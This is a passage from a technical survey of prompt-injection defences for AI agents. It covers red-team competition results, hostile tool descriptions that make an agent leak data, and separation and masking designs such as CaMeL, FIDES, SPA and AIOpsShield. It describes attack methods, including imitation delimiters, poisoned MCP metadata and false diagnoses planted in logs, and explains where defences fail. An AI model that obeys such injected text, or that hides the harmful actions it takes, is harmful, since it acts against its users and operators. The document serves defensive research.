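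Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was partway through a task, and was told exactly which harmful action to make the agent take. Participants could write in only one fixed place that an attacker might plausibly control. In the tool-use scenarios, this was typically a named field in a tool's result, such as a message or a review. The coding scenarios used places such as comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to take the harmful action and leave it out of its final reply.

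The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus in 13. The success rate was 4.8% for tool-use agents, 3.1% for agents operating a graphical interface and 2.5% for coding agents.

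These rates are much lower than the 90% in the AIOpsDoom trials, but those trials repeated a finished attack, while the competition counted every failed experiment, including those by beginners. The competition also required attacks to hide the action, which lowered its rates further. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the rules about its reply in roughly half of those. The 16% is more relevant for an infrastructure agent that runs unattended, because openly reporting a deleted volume afterwards doesn't prevent the deletion.

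In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation, which a stranger writing a label can't do, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't run out of ideas against even the strongest models.

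Meta's SecAlign-70B was one of the 13 models, and despite its special training, it was not among the most robust. Dziemian and colleagues collected up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario for later testing. Of these, 217 had succeeded against SecAlign-70B and 44 against Opus 4.5, although SecAlign-70B took part in fewer scenarios. They group SecAlign-70B with the open-weight models, which were generally less robust.

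The competition also shows why a parser's guarantee that text in a field stays data doesn't carry over to a model. Participants often used imitation delimiters, text made to look like the end of a field or the start of a new message. A parser would treat these as ordinary characters. Attempts that used them succeeded 4.0% of the time, slightly above the overall rate. Most attempts mixed several strategies, so the delimiters may not have caused the successes, but being inside a field plainly did not make them useless.

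When the researchers replayed the collected attacks on other models, those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded only against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An operator who tests an agent with a public collection of attacks on weaker models may therefore overestimate the agent's resistance to attack.

### Figures for newer models

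In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' safety tests, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 in coding tests, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, with 200 attempts per scenario.

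An older card shows how much such figures depend on the test. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. The same model sometimes copied injected commands in LogJack, so its perfect coding score would have been a poor predictor of how it handled logs.

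TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks in chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Infrastructure agents mainly face the second kind.

The rates above are for models that already have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both appeared in September. The trend is encouraging, particularly for coding. But a rate of 0.41% is not negligible for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' issues, and an attacker can usually try again by opening another issue.

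### Prose inside tool schemas

Even a typed schema contains free text. Before an agent can call a tool, the model has to read a definition of it, like this invented and simplified one:

```json
{
  "name": "restart_container",
  "description": "Restarts one container. Read its logs first.",
  "parameters": {
    "container_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{12}$",
      "description": "The ID shown by list_containers."
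    }
  }
}
```

A validator enforces the pattern, so the container's ID can only be 12 hexadecimal digits. The validator ignores both descriptions, which are written for the model. The instruction to read the logs first is legitimate, and the model should follow it. But if the MCP server comes from another company, an outsider writes the descriptions, and the model may read them before it fetches any records.

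In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who runs such a server and persuades someone to enable it alongside a legitimate one. The attacker writes metadata meant to get the agent to finish its real task and then make one more tool call, which sends the user's request and the legitimate server's response to the attacker.

A test on 160 GitHub tasks with GPT-4o compared four positions for a short instruction: the tool's name, a parameter's name, a parameter's default value and the tool's description. The description had the highest attack success rate. It was also the only position that comfortably held ordinary sentences, since the others have to look like code. This fits the general pattern that free-text fields are the most dangerous, but testing one short instruction on one model doesn't show that the other three positions are safe.

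The researchers then used fuller descriptions with five servers and four models. In the 18 combinations where the agent could use the tools properly, the attack succeeded 63% to 100% of the time. In 16 of those, the share of real tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who checked only whether the tasks were done would usually not notice the attack. The attack never succeeded in the other two combinations, both with GPT-5, but only because the model wrote invalid tool calls, much as the small model did in *DefenseComposer*.

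Suspicious wording is a poor guide to which tool descriptions are hostile. A detector that looks for instructions flagged 91% of the injected descriptions and 86% of the honest ones, because honest descriptions normally include instructions on when and how to use the tool. Hu and colleagues recommend that the program running the agent decide whether to authorise each extra call or transfer of data between servers, without treating a tool's description as permission.

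## Typed values passed between models

Tool descriptions have to be prose, but much of what an agent handles could be passed as numbers or fixed choices. Developers use types to check the arguments of tool calls and to force a model's output into a schema. Both fix the form of an action, but the agent can still choose the wrong valid action. Some newer designs split the agent, so that one model reads untrusted text and passes only typed values to the model that acts. This keeps the attacker's sentences from reaching the model that chooses the action, but usually makes the agent somewhat less useful.

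### Valid tool calls and well-formed output

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program running an agent usually parses each tool call with a JSON schema before deciding whether to carry it out. A restart tool's schema can reject a shell command where a container ID belongs. But the payment database's container also has a valid ID, so if injected text gets the agent to restart that database, the call passes the schema check.

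Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is writing. Before the model chooses each token, the software removes any candidate that would break the schema, so the output always matches it. But if the schema allows restart, scale or delete, the model still has to pick one after reading the injected text.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much a schema helps without a split. They tried 22,899 attacks from an earlier Microsoft challenge on an email assistant based on GPT-5 mini, and 649 succeeded. They then repeated those 649 against three defences:

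- **A schema only:** one agent had to put its summary of the emails into JSON. 92 attacks succeeded (14.2%).
- **A split only:** one agent read the emails but couldn't send any, and another could send emails but saw only the first agent's summary. Two attacks succeeded (0.3%).
- **Both:** no attacks succeeded.

The JSON included a free-text summary field, where attacks could place instructions. Even with both defences, injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries, but the sending agent happened not to act on it. The absence of successful attacks therefore depends partly on how one model responded to attacks written to beat a single agent. Splitting the work between agents gives a firmer guarantee if no free text from outside sources passes between them.

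### The dual-model pattern

The idea of such a split goes back to Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model, or planner, has the tools and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model, or reader, sees untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of a repository's description, the process runs like this:

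1. The planner asks for the description. The controller fetches it, stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of that variable. The controller puts the real text into the reader's prompt.
3. The reader writes a summary, which the controller stores in a second variable.
4. The planner tells the controller to show the second variable to the user.

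Pillar's attack on Ask Gordon began with much the same request. Under this design, the model that read the hostile description would have had no tools, so it could not have fetched the outside page or looked up the user's builds. The user would still have received a summary, though the attacker might have distorted it.

The pattern guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call, provided that the user's own request is trustworthy and the controller never passes the reader's prose to the planner. Willison's one exception is that the reader may sort text into fixed categories, as long as software confirms that the answer is one of them before it reaches the planner. Later designs with typed values build on this exception.

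Willison published the idea without measuring an attack success rate or utility, and called it "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also doesn't stop injected text from changing the values a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to restart the container named in a support ticket. The planner correctly decides to read the ticket, extract the ID and restart that container, but text in the ticket makes the reader return a different ID, so the wrong container restarts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same weakness in an assistant that emails calendar data, where an injection can alter the content of the message.

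### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any untrusted text. For the support ticket, it might write something like this invented example:

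```python
ticket = get_ticket(4821)
container = ask_reader("Which container does this ticket name?",
                       ticket, output_type=ContainerID)
restart_container(container)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. The reader has to return a well-formed ID, so it can't return a sentence. The interpreter also records that the ID came from a ticket, which an outsider may have written. Before the restart, it checks the operator's policy, which might accept IDs only from trusted sources and refer the rest to a person. The type check alone would have accepted the wrong container's ID.

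In CaMeL, untrusted data can select among branches already in the plan but cannot add new ones (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). CaMeL's policies also restrict which data may reach which tool. CaMeL assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that someone writes and maintains correct policies. The planner has to know the structure of every tool's result in advance, because it writes code to process results it will never see. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the policies are "temporally local", so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole sequence of calls.

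A fixed plan gives little protection if it contains too many branches. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an extreme case while running CaMeL without policies. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool.

The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, where every agent ran CaMeL, a coordinating agent received hostile text from a database and included a summary of it in a request to a second agent. The second agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned an email to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. An infrastructure agent that forwards log excerpts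 to a specialist agent would need the same arrangement.

### Type-directed privilege separation

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before the agent has read any untrusted text, so tasks whose steps depend on that text are hard to handle. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*) describes a design in which the model that reads untrusted text can pass some information to the model that acts. The reading model may send whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. It may also send short lists of these, but no free text.

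The hardest of their three test cases was an agent that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. It works in six steps:

1. The reader studies the bug report and explores its own copy of the code.
2. It returns the type of bug and the likely size of the fix, both from fixed lists, along with the places in the code that seem relevant. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role from another fixed list.
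3. Software turns the file numbers back into file names.
4. A second model, which sees these values and a clean copy of the code but not the report, drafts three repair plans.
5. A judge that has access to the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
6. The acting model receives that plan and the list of places, and writes the fix in another clean copy.

The plans are prose, but the model that wrote them had never seen the attacker's text. The design guarantees that no sentence from an outsider reaches the model that writes the final fix.

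Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers and fixed choices cannot express an instruction. But a long enough list of numbers can spell out a sentence, so they cap the length of lists. A whole number with no upper limit could also encode a sentence, so a careful developer would set a range too. The design assumes that every fixed choice the developer lists is harmless. It doesn't cover attacks that trick the reader into returning false but valid values, which the researchers treat as a separate problem.

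### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, proposed by Costa and colleagues, marks each piece of data to show whether its source is trusted and who may read it. The researchers call these markings labels, but they are unrelated to container labels. FIDES hides a value only when showing it would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. When the planner asks for a container's record, it might see the status and the memory limit, with a variable name in place of the description.

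The planner can query the reader about a hidden value and specify the type of the answer. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values up through fixed lists to strings. In one example, a user wants a calendar event if any recent email contains a meeting request. The planner receives only a yes or no. A policy may then allow the calendar call because untrusted text has influenced the planner by only one bit. The meeting details go from the reader to the calendar in a variable that the planner never opens.

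With suitable policies, FIDES guarantees that untrusted text can't influence an important tool call beyond what those policies permit. It assumes that the user's request, the tool descriptions and the markings are reliable. Its formal secrecy guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Garby and colleagues object that the exception for small types is hard to audit, because a permitted value looks the same whether it is the intended answer or a leak.

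### SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses similar markings, but an untrusted value stays untrusted however small its type, even after the reader has reduced it to a yes or no.

The planner writes one complete plan for each request, in a small language with six kinds of step. Before anything runs, a checker follows the markings through the plan, including both branches of every condition. If untrusted data would influence a tool that requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan, and the planner cannot try again. Otherwise, an interpreter carries out the plan exactly as written. SPA can also reuse results from earlier requests, keeping their markings and showing the planner only a description of what each result contains.

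These rules can block even a cautious use of logs. Suppose a plan restarts a service only if the reader finds in a log that the service ran out of memory. Because the log is untrusted, the decision to restart is untrusted too, and SPA rejects the plan unless the operator lets the restart tool accept untrusted input.

SPA guarantees that tool results can't rewrite the plan and that every flow of data obeys the operator's rules. It assumes the user's request and those rules are trustworthy. In its standard mode, the planner also reads the tool descriptions, so a hostile description could influence the plan. An optional mode hides the descriptions from the planner, but about three quarters of runs failed in that mode because SPA couldn't match the planned tools to real ones.

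### Attack success rates and utility

The table compares results with each protection off and on. For CaMeL, "off" means without its policies, and for SPA, without its checks on markings, so their "off" figures still include the separation between planner and reader. For FIDES and type-directed privilege separation, the "off" figures are for an ordinary agent.

| Design | Test | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
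|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, banking tasks only | A few attacks | None | Roughly 75% | 37.5% |
| Type-directed privilege separation | Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Type-directed privilege separation | Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Type-directed privilege separation | Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | 152 attacks | None | 84% | 50% |
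| SPA | AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo, with tasks spread over several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues. The FIDES utility figures are averages that give AgentDojo's four groups of tasks equal weight. The tests used different models, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. *SecureClaw* (2026), which promotes a rival design, also tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

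SPA's attack success rate was already 0.4% without its checks, because the planner had fixed the plan before any injected text arrived. Garby and colleagues found that a fixed plan would be enough to stop the attack in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairings in AgentDojo's banking tests, because those attacks needed a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would never include. Policies and markings matter mainly for the other 47, in which the attacker can work within the plan, for instance by changing who receives a payment. A design can therefore have a low overall attack success rate even if its checks perform poorly on the attacks they are meant to stop.

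The attack success rates of zero for type-directed privilege separation come from a single fixed injection text in each case study. These results confirm that the software worked as designed, but the case for the method rests on the argument about types.

The zero result for FIDES calls for more caution because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also left constrained decoding out of the test because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the result is no evidence that letting yes-or-no values through is safe.

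Most of the utility losses are large, and many occur because the rules work as intended. With SPA's checks on, about 53% of runs on the standard benchmark ended with a rejected plan, though many of the rejected plans were legitimate. They were usually rejected because they would have passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input.

CaMeL reduces utility less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Utility fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate security test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show whether CaMeL makes that model more secure.

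### Twenty bits and one wrong answer

FIDES ranks types by information capacity, which has a simple measure. A field with N possible values can carry log₂ N bits. Suppose an agent decides whether to run container images that developers have requested. A reader studies each image's description and returns an invented record like this one:

```json
{
  "purpose": "database",
  "port": 5432,
  "approve": true
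}
```

The purpose is one of eight words (3 bits), the port is a number from 0 to 65,535 (16 bits), and the approval is 1 bit. The record can therefore carry 20 bits in total, which allows about a million different messages, however long the description is.

A Kubernetes label value, by comparison, can have up to 63 characters, each from a set of 65, so it can carry about 63 × log₂ 65, or 379 bits. (The first and last characters must be letters or digits, which barely changes the total.) The reader's whole record carries about as much information as three of those characters, so an attacker who controlled every bit of it still couldn't send the planner a sentence.

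However, the harm depends on what the agent does with the bits. The purpose and the port take up 19 of the 20, and an error there might cause a failed connection. The last bit determines whether the attacker's image runs. The reader has seen the full hostile description, and the schema doesn't make the reader any harder to fool. Gros and Gleave's tests with maths answers showed how easily injected text can sway a model's verdict. If the reader wrongly approves the image, the planner will run it, as the operator designed it to.

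A better schema would have the reader return facts that software can check, and would base the verdict on something the attacker can't write. Software could compare the reported port with the one the container uses, and approve the image only if it came from a publisher on the operator's list. The description might then affect only how the agent files the image.

When many people write the text, the agent can also combine the results from each person's text. In the shopping test, the reader gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, and software passed on the median of each score. One hostile review usually can't move a median far. An image description has only one author, so this method wouldn't help here.

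Only some typed schemas would block the false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom study. If the reader could only choose from a list of repairs, it could not pass on the address of the attacker's software. But the attacker also wanted a rollback to an earlier version, which is a normal repair and would probably be on the list.

### When the task needs the prose

Operations work often depends on wording that nobody could have listed in advance. An unfamiliar error message may be the only clue to an outage, and a reader limited to ten known causes would have to answer "other". *Twin Agent* (2026) makes the related objection that designs that fix the plan first are less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, where the agent has to keep inspecting results and changing its approach. Diagnosing an outage requires much the same process.

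The bug-fixing test supports the objection, because the same model fixed about 50% more bugs without the protection. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. They reply that the protected model's 45.0% is still substantial and close to the 48.0% that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved without protection. They also expect better models to help, and the results for CaMeL with stronger models give some support to that expectation. But an operator choosing a design today has to accept a large loss compared with running the same model unprotected.

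Their stronger reply is that the agent as a whole doesn't lose access to the prose. The reader can study all of it, run its own investigation and point to trusted material, as it does with files and line numbers. In an outage, it might return a service's number in the operator's inventory and the minute the trouble began. The planner itself could then look up recent changes to that service. If an engineer needs the exact wording, the controller can display it without showing it to the planner. This would work well for sorting alerts and for common faults, where the operator knows the possible answers, but would help less with a new kind of failure.

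Girrens and Wang suggest loosening the rules selectively by marking individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument of a tool, or raising the trust of a value after an explicit check. Garby and colleagues tested one such override, which lets the agent's program explicitly declare that it will trust a particular value. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

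Both successes came from one pairing: the user asked the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL, FIDES and another system ran into similar cases, and see this as a limit of any defence based on where data comes from. Such a defence can refuse every instruction in the file or allow them all, but it can't distinguish a real bill from a false one. An operator who asks an agent to apply whatever fix a public issue recommends has the same problem.

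## Replacing untrusted values with placeholders

Telemetry is more predictable than a bug report because an outsider usually fills in only one or two fields in each log entry. Ordinary software can remove that text before the agent reads it, without a second model. This is a form of sanitization, which means removing, replacing or rewriting untrusted values before they reach the agent.

Pasquini and colleagues, who carried out the AIOpsDoom attack, also built a defence called AIOpsShield. It replaces each untrusted value in the telemetry with a placeholder before the agent reads it. Operators don't have to change the agent or the application.

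### Finding the fields that outsiders can fill

The operator first has to establish which parts of the telemetry an outsider can write. AIOpsShield does this by experiment, before the agent goes into service:

1. A crawler records browsing sessions on the application and lists its endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests. The operator can add any that the crawler missed.
2. A second program sends faulty requests to these endpoints, with a harmless marker string in the fields that a visitor controls.
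3. The software collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, allowing for changes of capitals and common encodings. Wherever the marker turns up, a visitor's words could too.
4. The software derives a template for each of these entries, with the help of a language model. The template separates the fixed words from the values and gives each value a descriptive name, such as "username". Values that contained the marker count as untrusted.

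For an ordinary log message, the template is a regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against text. A pattern written for a plain marker might fail on a username full of punctuation. The software therefore replaces the marker with random strings of printable characters, shows the model five versions of the entry and asks for one pattern that fits them all. If the pattern fails a test, the model gets an error message and tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still suggest that a person check the results, because they can't guarantee that a pattern will work on every input.

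Before launch, a language model writes the rules for this defence against prompt injection. It uses telemetry that contains no text from outside users, so an attacker has no way to inject instructions at that stage.

### One log entry, before and after

The invented failed login from earlier might look like this as a single log entry:

```text
2026-11-03T09:14:22Z ERROR login: User "maria.k" is not registered,
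  client 203.0.113.24, referrer "https://shop.example.com/basket"
```

During setup, the marker would have appeared in the username and the referrer, but not in the time, the service name or the client's network address. When the agent asks for the log, AIOpsShield matches the entry to its template, replaces the two untrusted values and puts the entry back together:

```text
2026-11-03T09:14:22Z ERROR login: User "User#12" is not registered,
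  client 203.0.113.24, referrer "Referrer_url#16"
```

The agent can still see what happened, when, and in which service. It can also tell whether two values are the same, because AIOpsShield gives a repeated value the same placeholder, even in later runs. This matters because forty failed logins for User#12 suggest a different problem from forty failed logins under forty different names.

The agent can't see the value that a placeholder replaces, so it can't tell whether a username was a misspelling, an email address typed in the wrong box or a paragraph of false diagnosis.

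The original entry stays in the log store, where an engineer can read it. The August 2025 version of the paper also describes restoring the original values in the agent's finished report. It warns operators not to do this if another agent will read the report, because the injected text would reach that agent.

### The three assumptions

AIOpsShield relies on three properties of telemetry:

1. An application produces a fixed set of entry formats, which the operator can list before deployment.
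2. Software can parse each entry into its parts.
3. Text supplied by users matters little when diagnosing a fault.

In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a post for the RSA Conference website, Koetzle and Pasquini call the first two claims straightforward to verify. They say the claim about users' text "isn't obvious", which is why the researchers tested it.

### What the tests found

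Setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking site and 132 for the astronomy shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, which had succeeded in about 90% of trials against unprotected agents. None succeeded this time, because AIOpsShield replaced all the injected text before it reached the agent.

The test favoured the defence. AIOpsShield looks for untrusted fields with the same crawler and request generator that the attack uses, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field that setup had missed. The attacker also didn't adapt the text to the templates. The result is good evidence that the templates work on the entries they were made for, but weak evidence that setup would find every such entry in another company's systems. No one appears to have published an independent replication. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeats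 the finding in a survey of earlier work.

To measure utility, Pasquini and colleagues had the Flash agent, using GPT-4.1, attempt 12 tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that introduces faults into test applications. They ran each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without it, and made no attacks. The table groups their results by incident stage.

| Stage | Successful runs without AIOpsShield | Successful runs with AIOpsShield |
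|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locating it | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Analysing its cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing it | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| All stages | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

A difference of one run could easily be due to chance, and Pasquini and colleagues conclude that masking has a negligible effect on utility. The test is too narrow to support that conclusion in general. Five of the 12 tasks failed in every run under both conditions. The agent never analysed a cause correctly even with the full telemetry, so masking could not have made it worse at the task where users' text seems most likely to matter.

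The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and text from visitors doesn't help find either. The benchmark has more than 40 scenarios, and the comparison left out the astronomy shop, which needed the most templates. With so few runs, a real loss of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How injected text can still get through

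AIOpsShield replaces values only in entries that match a template, so entries from an endpoint that setup missed reach the agent unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a thorough setup is unlikely to miss an endpoint, because operators can read their own source code and attackers usually can't. That is reasonable for software the operator wrote, but less reasonable for a database or web server from another supplier. Setup also finds only the entries that the application writes while setup is running. If the system is healthy then, setup will miss error messages that appear only when the database is down, which the agent would read during an outage.

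The patterns can also fail. The August 2025 version of the paper said that AIOpsShield fully prevents injection through telemetry if it is properly built and configured. The published version is more cautious and says that some entries may have no structure that a pattern can capture.

Research on log parsing suggests how hard it is to separate the fixed words in a log from the changing values. *Did We Miss Something Important?* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared tools that do this on 16 collections of logs. Three established tools handled an average of 74.5% to 82.5% of lines correctly, and the researchers' own tool handled 96.1%. AIOpsShield should make fewer mistakes because the marker strings show which values came from outside, but an attacker only needs one pattern to fail.

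Software updates are probably the biggest practical problem, because they mean the operator can't be assumed to know every format in advance. *FlexParser* (2021) gives the example of a developer who changes "Number of steps" to "Number of strides" in a message, after which the old pattern no longer matches. *EvLog* (2023) compared two major versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data, and found that nearly 24% of the logging statements had changed. Most of these changes were additions or removals that accounted for less than 0.1% of the collected logs. The few rewordings affected common messages, so they changed almost 10% of the log messages. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, also warns that an accurate list of templates can become outdated.

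Operators can handle this by repeating the setup for every release, which is practical because most of it is automatic. They should use a test copy of the application, since the live system's telemetry already contains text from outsiders. They could also withhold any entry that matches no template, but AIOpsShield makes templates only for entries that outsiders can influence, so operators would need to add templates for all the trusted entries. The agent would also not see a new kind of error until someone added a template for it.

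Attackers can also use channels other than telemetry. For example, Pasquini and colleagues say that AIOpsShield can't stop an attacker who gets a malicious tool into the agent's toolbox. It also wouldn't help much with the false Sentry reports, because masking would leave the agent with little information. In an interview for CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini therefore also recommended isolating the agent's actions and asking a person to confirm the riskiest ones.

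Masking doesn't prevent an attacker from causing errors. The agent would still receive an alert about a burst of failed requests and might misdiagnose it, though the attacker could no longer supply the diagnosis.

### When the value is the clue

Suppose the shop's basket page contains a broken link. Each click causes an error, and the log records the basket page as the referrer. Masking replaces that referrer with the same placeholder in every error, so the agent can tell that a single page is responsible but not which one. An engineer can find the page if the software restores the original values in the agent's report, but an agent that makes repairs without help could not find it.

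A fault that depends on what the value contains is harder to diagnose. If the login service crashes whenever a username has an accented letter, the agent sees a different placeholder for each affected user and can't tell what the names have in common. Software could add simple facts to each placeholder, such as the value's length and the kinds of characters in it, without revealing any of its words. That would help with this fault only if someone had thought to include accented letters among those facts.

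Li and colleagues also studied how much engineers rely on the values that log parsers discard. They sorted 2,188 of these values into ten categories and surveyed 22 Microsoft staff about them. On average across the categories, 47% of respondents said the values were usually important, 41% said they could be important in some situations, and 13% said they were usually unimportant.

Many of those values come from the system itself, and AIOpsShield would leave them in place. For example, 68% of respondents considered status codes usually important, and visitors can rarely choose those. But half of the respondents considered locations usually important, which include web addresses and file paths that visitors often can choose. The survey measured opinions, not failed diagnoses, so it can't show how often masking would hide the cause of a fault. It does suggest that users' text matters more than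 AIOpsShield's design assumes.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) evaluated a cruder form of sanitization, which strips characters that an attacker could use to imitate the structure of a record. Attacks succeeded less often, but utility fell sharply because stripping also damaged web addresses and file paths that legitimate tasks needed.

The conflict is sharpest in security work, where an investigator often wants to know exactly what the intruder wrote. Pasquini and colleagues expect attacks like theirs to work against agents that investigate intrusions, since these agents read much the same telemetry. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever writes or requests a file in cloud storage chooses the name that appears in the log. An intruder could put an instruction in that name, but the name may also be the best evidence of what the intruder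 was looking for.

### Commit messages and image descriptions

Masking fails for commit messages and image descriptions, even though they are easy to parse and their format is known in advance, because their prose is the reason to read them. A reviewer reads a commit message to learn what a change is supposed to do, and a placeholder shows only that a message exists. The same is true of the repository description in Pillar's test of Ask Gordon. Pasquini and colleagues accept this limit and contrast telemetry with web content, which they call irreplaceable in general uses of language models.

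Masking can also remove a useful warning. If a placeholder replaced the description in the sample container record, an agent might raise the memory limit without asking the billing team.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest comparable system and reports some measurements of it. The system hides other people's text from agents that operate websites. The site's owner marks the elements that contain such text, and the agent sees a labelled placeholder for each. The agent can ask a separate model about a hidden element, but that model must answer with a typed value.

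The researchers tested this on GitLab, where the agents could still do most of the 41 kinds of task. The agents declared four kinds unsolvable, including listing a project's top contributors and finding a contributor's email address. The researchers also give the example of asking what new feature an issue requests, which can't be answered with a number or a fixed choice. Letting the separate model return free text restored the lost utility, but a user had to approve each piece of text.

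In a separate test on GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against a masked one. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left one field, the issue description, unmasked, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, even though the agent's instructions still warned it about malicious content. The estimates are rough, but they show that overlooking one field can bring back part of the risk.

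Such oversights are likely if nobody labels the fields by hand. The researchers removed all the text from a page, so that nobody could inject instructions into the labelling, and asked a model to find the untrusted parts from the page's structure. It found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about one in ten on GitLab. AIOpsShield's marker strings are more direct because they show where an outsider's text ends up, but they require permission to send test requests to the application.

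Hiding names also makes it harder for an agent to choose the right object. To find a particular project, the agent has to ask the separate model about each hidden name until it gets a yes. Nikolić and colleagues describe how a false yes could send the agent to the wrong project, much as a false ID could restart the wrong container in the support-ticket example.

### Placeholders for privacy

Some operations tools already use placeholders, but they do so to keep private information from the company that runs the model. OpenSRE, an agent that investigates incidents, has an option, off by default, to replace pod names, network addresses and other identifiers with numbered placeholders and restore them in its final report. Edge Delta's *what the model never sees* describes replacing each password or access key with a short fingerprint, so that a model can tell when two services share one. It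 replaces only the secret part of a value, so a database address keeps the host name that the agent needs. Replacing only part of a value works for secrets because they have a recognisable form, but injected text can take up any part of a web address.

Privacy masking also provides some evidence that placeholders needn't make a system less useful. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant that answers technical support questions at a government agency by consulting past tickets. Its developers replaced usernames, project codes and other identifiers in 81% of the tickets. The assistant's answers improved, because the model stopped copying details from someone else's case. However, the developers had compiled their list of usernames from structured parts of the tickets. It did not cover full names in ordinary prose, so they had to build a second list.

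These tools protect poorly against prompt injection because they look for particular kinds of identifier, and a false diagnosis written in plain English doesn't resemble any of them. In the example on K8sGPT's *Privacy* page, the anonymising option hides the names and namespaces of Deployments, which are short strings without spaces. But the data that the tool collects about pods, and can send to a model, includes status and event messages, which have far more room for a sentence.

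## Detecting, rewriting and marking suspect text

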